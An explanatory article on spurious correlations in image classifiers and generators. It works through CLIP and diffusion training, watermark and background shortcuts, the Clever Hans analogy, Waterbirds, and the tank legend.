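# Spurious correlations and conceptual understanding in image classifiers and image generators

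## How image models link pictures to words, and when a link is spurious

An image generator given the prompt "a howling wolf" also draws a moon. Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025) found in *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* that the moon and the night sky appeared even when they asked for a howling wolf and a flying bat "at midday".

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a visual feature and a word that holds in a model's training examples but is not part of what the word means, so it can fail elsewhere. Image classifiers, which name what is in pictures, and image generators, which make pictures from words, both learn such links, but in different ways.

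### Classifiers

A classifier takes an image and returns a label, or a probability for each label on a fixed list. ImageNet, the collection of photographs behind much of the research on this subject, has 1,000 labels, among them "tench" (a freshwater fish) and "scuba diver". A neural network turns the pixels into a list of numbers, the image's embedding, and from the embedding it computes one score per label. The scores can be any numbers at all. A function called the softmax converts them into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

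$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_k$ is the score for label $k$ and $p_k$ its probability. During training the network receives images whose correct label $y$ somebody has already supplied, and it pays a penalty, the cross-entropy loss, that depends on how much probability it gave to that label:

$$L = -\log p_y$$

The loss is about 0.11 when the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and 2.3 when it is 0.1. The training algorithm then changes the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this many times.

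The loss depends only on the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A network that assigns 0.9 to "cow" because of the horns has the same loss as one that assigns 0.9 because of the grass. In their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) state formally that the quantity minimised in training does not depend on which attributes of the image are accidental.

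### Models that match images with captions

A classifier with a fixed list of labels needs new labelled photographs for every label added. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) replaced the labels with ordinary text to train CLIP, an OpenAI model. They collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet, searching for text that contained one of 500,000 queries. They based the query list on every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia.

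CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and both produce embeddings of the same length, so that one can compare a picture with a sentence directly. The comparison is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In training, CLIP receives a batch of $N$ images with their $N$ captions and computes the similarity of every image to every caption, which gives a table of $N \times N$ numbers. Only the $N$ entries on the diagonal belong to real pairs. Training pushes those up and the other $N^2 - N$ down. For image $i$, with all embeddings scaled to length 1, the loss is

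$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{\,u_i \cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,u_i \cdot v_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, controls how sharply a difference in similarity becomes a difference in probability. This is the classifier's loss again, with captions where the labels used to be. Each row of the table, as *Generative Models* (2026) describes it, is a classification task with $N$ possible answers, and each column is the reverse task of finding the image for a caption. CLIP averages the two losses. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the model had to pick one caption out of 32,768.

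Once trained, CLIP can classify images using labels it was not trained to predict. It embeds the image and the name or a short description of each candidate label, then the label most similar to the image is chosen. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that ResNet-50 was trained on.

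The text that accompanies a picture on the internet may describe the picture, comment on it or be only loosely related to it, and it doesn't list everything the picture shows. A model can lower its loss by using anything in the image that helps it pick out the right text, whether that is the cow, the pasture or a logo in the corner.

### Text-to-image diffusion models

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written prompt. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) described the design that became the basis of Stable Diffusion, an openly released generator. The parts of this design recur in most later systems.

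To save computation, the model does not work on pixels. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and restore it, first shrinks the picture to a smaller grid of numbers $z$. Training then consists of spoiling and repairing. The training program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the grid, in an amount set by a randomly chosen step $t$, and the denoising network has to work out from the spoiled grid $z_t$ and the caption which noise went in. Its loss is the squared error of that guess, averaged over images, noise and steps:

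$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $c$ stands for the caption. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise, removes some of it, and goes round again. Huberman and colleagues used 50 such steps. At the end the autoencoder expands the clean grid into a picture.

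The caption or prompt reaches the network through a text encoder, which turns it into embeddings, one for each word or piece of a word. What links these to places in the picture is a step called cross-attention. Each region of the emerging image produces a list of numbers called a query, and each word produces two lists, a key and a value. The region compares its query with all the keys, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and receives the correspondingly weighted mixture of the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ for the length of a key, the formula in Rombach and colleagues' paper is

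$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V$$

Researchers can plot the weights for a single word as a map over the image. Huberman and colleagues used such a map to trace the moon to the word "howling".

The last part is guidance, a setting that pushes the image to match its prompt more strongly than plain sampling would. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to predict the noise both with a condition, such as a class label, and without one, simply by deleting the condition from a random share of the training examples. In a text-to-image model the condition is the prompt. At generation time they combined the two predictions:

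$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

This formula can be rearranged as the prediction with the prompt plus $w$ times the difference the prompt makes. At $w = 0$, the model uses the prediction with the prompt unchanged. As $w$ grows, the formula exaggerates the prompt's effect and, as *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) explains, moves the image away from what the network would have produced without a prompt. Individual images get better, but the set of images gets less varied. Ho and Salimans measured this trade-off, which users of these systems make all the time.

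Newer generators have changed some of these parts. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) divides current transformer-based systems into diffusion models, such as FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image, and autoregressive models, which produce an image piece by piece as a sequence, much as a language model produces text. Many diffusion models no longer use one-way cross-attention. They put the embeddings of words and image patches into a single sequence in which each can draw on every other, so information also flows from the picture back to the words, as *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes. Qwen-Image-2.0 is an example. According to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), its text encoder is a complete vision-language model, which handles both images and text, and the developers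 leave it unchanged while they train the denoiser. They also use a "prompt enhancer" that refines the user's wording before generation, a practice known as prompt revision. Like earlier generators, these diffusion models still use an encoder for the words, a denoiser for the picture, and attention between them.

### Core features, context features and shortcuts

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, define an object's core features as the visual features that are always part of its definition, such as the shape of a cow. Context features, which they call "spurious features", are not part of the definition but tend to accompany the object. Examples are grass for cows, and fingers for sticking plasters, because people photograph plasters on fingers. To classify each feature, Singla and Feizi showed five paid volunteers from a crowdsourcing site the part of the image that a network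 responded to, asked whether it belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background, and took the majority answer. The distinction between core and context features is therefore a human judgment about what a word means, and cannot be computed from the images alone.

A spurious correlation can now have a formal statement. Let $y$ be a label and $a$ a context feature. The correlation between them is spurious when

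$$P_{\text{train}}(y \mid a)\ \text{is high} \quad\text{but}\quad P_{\text{use}}(y \mid a) \neq P_{\text{train}}(y \mid a)$$

that is, when the feature makes the label very probable in the training data and the probability is different where people use the model. Take a classifier for cows and camels, and suppose that 95 of every 100 training photographs with grass in them show a cow. Then $P_{\text{train}}(\text{cow} \mid \text{grass})$ is 0.95. Somebody now runs the classifier at a zoo whose camels live on a lawn, and there the figure is 0.5.

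A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on context features and works on the training data but fails when the context changes. An example is "If there is grass, answer cow." Its accuracy on grassy pictures equals $P(\text{cow} \mid \text{grass})$, so the same rule scores 95% in training and 50% at the zoo. A correlation in the data produces a shortcut only if a model bases its decisions on it, and a model can in principle learn from lopsided data without doing so.

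Ordinary testing does not reveal a shortcut, since developers usually draw the test images from the same pool as the training images. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a toy example. The researchers trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new drawings laid out the same way, but when they moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned the positions. At least three rules fitted the training pictures equally well: shape, position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the pictures showed that shape was the intended rule.

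Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) distinguish two origins of accidental links in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. Some links exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water, where waterbirds spend more time than landbirds do. Others come from how the data was collected. If every waterbird picture in a dataset carried a photographer's signature and no landbird picture did, the signature would predict the label perfectly but still be spurious. Steinmann and colleagues therefore reject definitions based on the strength of a correlation.

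### Spurious for which task?

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. When a photograph shows a cow on grass, the grass is irrelevant to naming the animal, but it matters more than the cow for deciding whether the scene is a meadow. Steinmann and colleagues make the same point with their bird example, where the water becomes the relevant feature and the plumage the spurious one if the task is to name the habitat.

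Statisticians use "spurious" differently, for a correlation that is not causal because it arose by chance or because a third factor produced both sides of it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and bright nights. Both depend on the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, but the brightness of the night still predicts the tide fairly well. Of the 287 machine-learning papers on the subject that Bell and Wang reviewed, only 12 relied on a causal definition. Others called a correlation spurious because it fails to carry over to new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80), or is one a human would not use (53). Many papers gave more than one of these reasons. The definition used here combines irrelevance with failure on new data.

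Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder". In one of their examples, an ImageNet photograph shows a person holding up a tench. The only label is "tench", so the angler counts as context, though anyone describing the picture would surely mention the angler. They also observe that no correlation holds under every conceivable change of circumstances, so requiring links to hold "in general" means nothing until someone specifies the circumstances. Both points seem right, but once people have chosen the task and the conditions of use, they can measure whether $P(y \mid a)$ changes and whether a given model's answers change with it.

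### Clever Hans

Researchers often call this problem the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans was said to read, count and do sums, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst published an investigation in 1907. He held up cards with numbers on them, and Hans tapped the number correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. Pfungst also tested Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not. Pfungst concluded in *Clever Hans* that questioners unknowingly bent forward slightly after setting a problem and jerked their heads up slightly at the correct tap, and that the horse started and stopped tapping in response to those movements. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen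 and colleagues (2019) applied the name to machine-learning models in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, and a recent survey of spurious correlations by Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) is titled *The Clever Hans Mirage*.

Hans's correct answers were not evidence that he could do arithmetic until someone tested him with a questioner who didn't know the number on the card. The same doubt applies to image models. A classifier that names a cow in a field, or a generator that draws a wolf under a moon, may have learned what the word refers to or only what usually appears with it. Ordinary pictures can't show which, because cows and fields usually appear together in them.

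## Classifiers that name an object by what surrounds it

Pfungst exposed Clever Hans by changing one thing about the trials and keeping the rest the same. That is often hard to do with image classifiers, because it is hard to separate a cow, for example, from the field around it. ImageNet's "carton" label is an exception because its accidental cue is a line of text, which researchers can add to any photograph.

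### The carton watermark

Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the characters name a carton factory or a person to contact there, so the pictures probably came from manufacturers' web pages. None of the 50 carton photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use to measure accuracy, has such a watermark. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified only 48% of those 50 correctly, although its accuracy over all 1,000 labels was 76%. Li and colleagues' saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the watermark in the training photographs.

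These observations fit a watermark shortcut but don't prove one. Cartons might just be hard to recognise, and saliency maps can mislead. Li and colleagues therefore built a test set called ImageNet-W by laying a semi-transparent line of Chinese characters over the centre of every photograph in the validation set, changing nothing else. The characters repeat the word for "shortcut" three times.

With the word "shortcut" overlaid on the photographs, ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose from 48% to 88%, a gain of 20 of the 50 photographs. The overlay hides part of the carton and should make it harder to recognise, so the rise is hard to explain except by a learned link between the writing and the label. The wording didn't matter much, since the networks responded to the overlay even though the factories' watermarks are worded differently.

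Li and colleagues put 19 models through the test. The table shows some of them, with changes in percentage points.

| Model | Images used in training | Accuracy without overlay | Change with overlay, all labels | Change with overlay, cartons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| ViT-L/16, a vision transformer | ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
| SWAG, with a new last layer trained on ImageNet | 3.6 billion from Instagram | 85.7% | −4.9 | +8 |
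| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's 400 million web images | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million web images | 72.7% | −4.9 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION, 2 billion web images | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 |
| Average of all 19 | | 78.6% | −10.7 | +26.7 |

The carton column is better evidence of a shortcut than the column for all labels, because an overlay across the middle of a picture covers the place where the object usually is, and that alone could lower a network's accuracy. In ResNet-50, the link to cartons clearly caused some of the loss. The average probability it assigned to "carton" rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%, and in one example it classified a goldfish as a carton. In the CLIP models, that probability rose by no more than 0.03 points while accuracy fell by about four, so mistaking objects for cartons does not explain their drop in accuracy.

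CLIP's gain on cartons is more surprising, because these CLIP models had not trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Li and colleagues also found many carton pictures with watermarks in LAION, an open collection of captioned web images, so the link apparently exists across the web, not just in ImageNet. However, the gain of 12 to 16 points is only six to eight photographs out of 50. The probability of "carton" on carton photographs rose by 12 to 14 points for the two models trained on LAION, but by less than two for OpenAI's own CLIP, so "carton" was probably already close to being that model's top choice for its six extra photographs.

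Writing in a picture also affects labels other than "carton". In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) took 998 ImageNet photographs and stamped seven random characters at a random place on each, in Chinese, Latin or Hindi script or in digits. For every label in 20 ImageNet networks, they measured how well the label's score separated stamped pictures from clean ones. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a random stamped picture scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 means that the score doesn't separate the two groups and 1 means that every stamped picture scores higher than every clean one. For Latin letters and the like, the most responsive labels were ones such as "web site" and "book jacket", whose objects normally carry writing. Chinese characters had a stronger effect, and it appeared in labels unrelated to writing, such as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and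 "safe". In GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, as many as 285 of the 1,000 labels responded. This count doesn't show how many photographs get the wrong name, because a label's score can change reliably without changing which label wins.

All of these networks are now several years old. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, ran a related test on CLIP and two later encoders: SigLIP 2, which Google trained on images with text, and DINOv2, which Meta trained on images alone. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a small classifier on top of each to recognise ten kinds of object. During this training they deliberately wrote each object's English name across its photographs, which planted a correlation between writing and label. Then they wrote wrong names on the test photographs and reported the pairs that did the most damage:

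| Test photographs | Word written on them | Accuracy lost, CLIP | Accuracy lost, SigLIP 2 | Accuracy lost, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | "husky" | 42 points | 16 points | 0 |
| Goldfish | "church" | 24 points | 12 points | 0 |

This experiment differs from the carton test in that the words were English and named objects, and the researchers planted the link themselves. Some of CLIP's drop in accuracy may not come from the planted link, since a written label can fool CLIP without any such training. DINOv2's small classifier was trained on the same lopsided data as the others but did not pick up the shortcut. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that an encoder trained without text never learns to pick out writing as a useful hint. The experiment does not show whether the Chinese overlay still sways current encoders towards "carton".

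Encoders trained without captions can also rely on accidental cues. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) examined CLIP and two encoders that learn from images alone, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, using a technique that traces which parts of two pictures make an encoder place them close together. On ImageNet photographs, the encoders matched pictures by logos or by people in the background.

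### Horses, dumbbells and hummingbirds

Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a much older, competition-winning classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag. The organisers of PASCAL VOC, an image-recognition competition, had gathered photographs automatically from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and many of the horse pictures had the tag on them. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers nor the contestants noticed the tags for many years.

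This classifier used hand-designed image features summarised as Fisher vectors. It was not a neural network, though people sometimes tell the story as if it were. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay about a more famous story of this kind, points out that Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested a neural network, and that it recognised the horses by the right parts of the picture. The same network may have used the sky to recognise aeroplanes.

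A shortcut can go unnoticed even in a dataset as closely studied as PASCAL VOC, because it may barely affect accuracy. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes an experiment with classifiers trained to tell zebras from horses. A varying share of the training images carried a watermark that was associated with zebras. When the share was 25%, the watermark was already among the parts of the image that influenced the classifiers most, yet adding it to the test images changed accuracy by only 3.6%. At the other extreme, the classifier had learned only the watermark, and called every marked animal a zebra and every unmarked one a horse. It scored 100% when the zebras were marked and the horses were not, and 50% on images without watermarks. The copyright tags in PASCAL VOC appeared in about 20% of images, which is in the range where accuracy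 gives almost no warning of a shortcut.

In *Inceptionism*, Google engineers Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) tried to find out what their networks had learned about particular objects. They started with random noise and changed it little by little to raise a classifier's score for one label, while requiring neighbouring pixels to resemble each other as they do in photographs. For "dumbbell", this produced dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The engineers guessed that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

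The pictures are good evidence that arms raised this network's dumbbell score. They don't show that it would have failed on a dumbbell lying on the floor, or that an arm alone would have produced the label, because the engineers published no test of either. The pictures also come from a single network that is now more than ten years old.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, turned the same basic technique into a search through all 1,000 ImageNet labels, and then did the missing test. In the ResNet-50 that they used, the score for a label is a weighted sum of the 2,048 numbers in the image's embedding. Neuhaus and colleagues looked at how the weighted numbers vary among the training photographs of one label and extracted the main directions of variation, a procedure called principal component analysis. This lets them write the score of label $k$ for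 an image $x$ as a sum of separate contributions:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + c_k$$

Here $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is what component $l$ adds to the score and $c_k$ is a constant. A component often corresponds to a recognisable group of photographs within the label. For "hummingbird", one corresponds to red garden feeders. A feeder is clearly visible in 15% of the hummingbird training photographs, and part of one is visible in another 15%.

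To find out what each component stood for, Neuhaus and colleagues started from a plain grey image and changed it to increase only that component. They used a network trained to withstand tiny changes designed to fool it, since an ordinary network would have produced meaningless noise. For each label, a researcher then looked at ten components, each with its artificial image, the five training photographs that activated it most, and maps of the important regions. If all of these centred on something other than the labelled object, the researcher marked the component as spurious. Reviewing a label took about 45 seconds, and reviewing all of ImageNet took about 13 hours. A second person then removed the doubtful ones, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 of the 1,000 labels.

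Neuhaus and colleagues tested classifiers on photographs from the web that show the accidental feature without the object. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled pictures of feeders without any bird "hummingbird". They gave the same label to feeders with bees on them, although "bee" is also an ImageNet label. Neuhaus and colleagues call a feature harmful when it is enough to trigger the label by itself. By this definition, a feeder is not harmful if it only makes a classifier more confident about a hummingbird next to it, as it would a person.

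ImageNet has no label for an empty feeder, so its validation set need not contain one, and a classifier can make this mistake without losing accuracy. Other accidental features cause confusion between two labels, such as the jets of water that appear with both fireboats and fountains. When the shared feature appears in more training photographs of one label than of the other, the classifier can associate it with the first label and give that label to objects of the second.

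Singla and Feizi had already searched ImageNet for spurious features with the help of human judges. To test whether these features mattered, they and their colleagues added noise to either the core or the spurious regions of images. Neuhaus and colleagues object that classification performance hardly differed between the two, which leaves it unclear whether any of the features could trigger a label alone. Their own web photographs show that the features they tested can. The photographs cannot be used to estimate how often the errors happen, because the search for them used the components and so favoured pictures with a strong response. The figure of 233 labels also depends on the method, which used one network, ten components per label, and the judgment of two people.

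### Cows on beaches

A classifier can label an image "hummingbird" when it shows a feeder but no bird. It can also miss an object that appears outside its usual surroundings. The best-known example is a cow on a beach, from a 2018 paper by Beery, Van Horn and Perona. Neuhaus and colleagues cite it as a case in which the classifier fails because there is no grass. The paper, *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, is a study about wildlife cameras, and it opens with the cow example only as an illustration, using a few photographs that a commercial labelling service had processed. That is too few to estimate how often classifiers miss cows on beaches.

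A later dataset, CounterAnimal, makes the same comparison on a larger scale. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe it as a set of photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, an app for recording wildlife. The photographs of each animal are grouped by background, for example polar bears on ice and polar bears on grass. CLIP did reasonably well on the common backgrounds and significantly worse on the uncommon ones. The groups show different individual animals, so some of the gap could come from distance, lighting or pose. Still, one would expect such a gap if CLIP's answers depend partly on the background.

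### A thermometer in a dark-skinned hand

Most of these accidental cues are harmless in themselves, but in a case from spring 2020 the cue seemed to be the colour of a person's skin. Many countries had begun to check travellers' temperatures with hand-held thermometers, which until then had been specialist items and rare in training photographs. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated systems, sent pictures of these thermometers to Google Vision Cloud, a commercial image-labelling service. *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* (Kayser-Bril, 2020) reported that the service returned the label "gun" for a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer, and "electronic device" for a similar picture with a light-skinned person.

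Two photographs of different people differ in more than skin colour, so AlgorithmWatch's second experiment is stronger evidence. It used a single picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer. The service labelled the picture "gun". With a salmon-coloured overlay on the hand, the label became "monocular" (or "tool", according to a later article by Kayser-Bril). Only the hand had changed, so for this picture, at least, the label depended on a context feature. The overlay may also have flattened the hand's shadows and texture, and testing overlays in other colours would have helped to rule that out as the cause.

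By 6 April, three days after AlgorithmWatch recorded its results, the service no longer returned "gun". Tracy Frey, a director at Google, called the result "unacceptable", wrote that it was important to recognise its connection with racism, and apologised. But she did not accept that skin colour was the cause. Google had investigated and found objects mislabelled as firearms "across a range of skin tones", and "no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone". Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher at Delft University of Technology who worked on bias in automated systems, tried several images herself. She thought the example might be "a case of inaccuracy without a statistical bias", and that nobody could call the system biased without more rigorous testing.

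Both of them could be right and the overlay experiment still be correct. Suppose that the service tends to label any unfamiliar device with a handle "gun", whoever is holding it. For some pictures "gun" and another label will have nearly equal scores, and then almost any change can tip the balance, a salmon-coloured patch included. Showing a statistical bias would take many pictures of thermometers, drills and telephones, in hands of different colours, and a comparison of two rates:

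$$P(\text{``gun''} \mid \text{dark-skinned hand, no gun}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{``gun''} \mid \text{light-skinned hand, no gun})$$

Kayser-Bril's article contains no such comparison, from AlgorithmWatch or from Google. Its explanation is that dark-skinned people "probably" appeared more often in violent scenes in the training data, which is plausible but a guess. Kayser-Bril's later article, *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, states that the precise causes could not be identified without an independent audit. It also reports a similar experiment with cartoon characters, in which a dark overlay on the skin was usually enough for Google's service to label a character an animal. This makes a one-off accident less likely, though the later article gives no counts either.

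The question also remains open after Google's repair. Frey said that the company had adjusted its confidence scores, and according to Kayser-Bril the service now shows "gun" only when the confidence is high. A stricter threshold will suppress many false alarms, but it can do so without making the underlying score any less dependent on the colour of the hand. This matters for weapon detection, which the researcher Deborah Raji told AlgorithmWatch was already in use in schools, concert halls and supermarkets in the United States. Raji warned that such systems "could easily have the same biases", but the article reports no test of one.

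### The husky and the tank

Kayser-Bril's first article also mentions research in which computer vision labelled dogs as wolves when they stood in snow. This is probably the most popular example of a spurious correlation, but the usual version omits the most important fact, that the researchers made the classifier bad on purpose. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published the experiment in 2016, in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*. They were testing whether LIME, their method for highlighting the parts of an image that led to a classifier's answer, would help people notice a faulty classifier. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes their statement that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally". After seeing the explanations, almost all the participants worked out that the classifier was relying on the snow, and they trusted it much less. The experiment is good evidence that such explanations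 can help people notice a spurious correlation, and it confirms that a classifier will learn one when somebody arranges the training pictures for it. It doesn't show how classifiers trained for real use distinguish wolves from dogs.

There is even less evidence for the tank story. In the usual telling, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did perfectly, but then somebody noticed that all the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all the pictures without them on sunny days. Other versions reverse the weather. The essay collects versions going back to 1992, which disagree about whether the tanks were American, Soviet or made of plywood, whether it happened in the 1960s or during the 1991 Gulf War, and whether the giveaway was the clouds, the shadows or the way the film was developed. None of them can be traced to a report of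 the experiment. In one version from 1992, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart called the story a "legend", but Hubert left that word out when he told it again in a book the same year.

The tank story may have started with a real event. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in a 2013 email that he had attended a talk in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier on a network that could detect tanks. Afterwards he remarked that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. The essay suggests that the talk was about work by Laveen Kanal and Neil Randall, who published a paper on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in 1964. That paper mentions no such failure, and a report from the same project describes a processing step that removes differences in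 overall brightness. The Army then classified the final reports, so the researchers could not publish an answer to any rumour. If this reconstruction is right, people who retold the story turned Fredkin's reasonable question into a finding.

The essay also argues that biased datasets are a real problem but a less serious one than the story suggests. It cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, in which the accuracy of a car classifier trained on ImageNet fell from 57% to 36% on PASCAL VOC pictures. That is a large loss, though the classifier had evidently learned something about cars that carried over. The essay adds that a trick that works for a single label should have trouble surviving in a network that learns many labels at once, because training "will constantly erode any category-specific tricks". This may be true of many tricks, but the carton watermark is useful for only a few of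 ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and it survived in every ImageNet-trained network that Li and colleagues tested.

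## Why training favours the accidental cue

Networks learn accidental cues such as the carton watermark for two reasons. In some datasets, the context is better evidence for the label than the object is, so even a perfect learner would rely on it. In others, the object alone determines the label, but networks still rely on the context because of how gradient descent, the usual training procedure, works.

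### When the context is the better evidence

Take the classifier for cows and camels again, this time with equally many photographs of each. Suppose that the shape of the animal points to the right label in 90% of the photographs, because some animals are far away or half hidden, and that the ground (grass or sand) points to the right label in 95%. Suppose too that, for a given label, one cue's mistakes have no bearing on the other's. The best way to combine such cues is to add their log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a cue is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

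$$\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} \approx 2.20 \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94$$

For a cow on grass, both cues normally point to "cow" and the sum is 5.14, which corresponds to a probability of 99.4%. For a cow on sand, the shape counts 2.20 towards "cow" and the ground 2.94 towards "camel". The difference is about 0.75, so the best predictor answers "camel" with a confidence of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.75}} \approx 68\%$$

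This mistake can occur even when training works as intended. The average cross-entropy loss is 0.33 for a predictor that uses only the shape, 0.20 for one that uses only the ground, and 0.12 for one that uses both, so minimising the loss favours using both. Whenever the two cues disagree, the combined predictor follows the ground, and the shape affects only its confidence. The combined predictor is right 95% of the time on the training data, but 50% of the time in a place where the ground carries no information. A predictor that used only the shape would still be right 90% of the time there.

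The example treats the shape as equally strong evidence in every photograph, but a cow in full view would count for far more than 2.20 and outweigh the sand. The general point still holds. Models tend to learn shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones, and Steinmann and colleagues list this among the causes of shortcuts.

### Waterbirds

The argument from log-odds fails when the core feature is always right. Its log-odds are then infinite, and the best predictor ignores the context. Researchers usually study this case with Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to say whether the bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, Sagawa and colleagues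 put 95% of the waterbirds in front of an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds in front of a forest. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the number of training images in each group:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that uses only the background labels 4,555 of these 4,795 images correctly, or 95.0%. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so the same rule gets 50%. The bird is always in the picture and its species determines the label, so a classifier could in principle label every image correctly from the bird alone. The original labels contain some errors, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on a corrected version.

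Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the standard way, starting from pretrained weights. After 300 passes through the training images, it classified all of them correctly. On test images its average accuracy was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination of object and context where it did worst, was only 60.0%. The background rule would score 95% and 0% on these two measures. A network stopped after one pass came close to that, with 93.8% and 6.7%. So the network seems to have learned to use the background first and the birds later, and not completely.

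By the end of training, the network correctly classified every training image, including all 240 birds on the "wrong" background, yet it often failed on new birds with mismatched backgrounds. A likely reason, mentioned by Steinmann and colleagues, is that large networks can memorise the exceptions instead of learning the relevant feature.

### Simplicity bias

One explanation for why classifiers learn the background first is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple rules before complicated ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. Colour separates swans from bears with roughly one straight cut and fails only on polar bears, while shape makes almost no mistakes but needs a boundary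 with more pieces.

In their main experiment with images, Shah and colleagues made each image by placing a handwritten digit above a vehicle. One class had a zero above a car and the other had a one above a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. They then replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a random image. Replacing the vehicles had practically no effect on the scores of four standard networks, including a ResNet-50, but replacing the digits scrambled the scores completely. One of these networks reached 95.4% when it had only cars and trucks to go by, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn.

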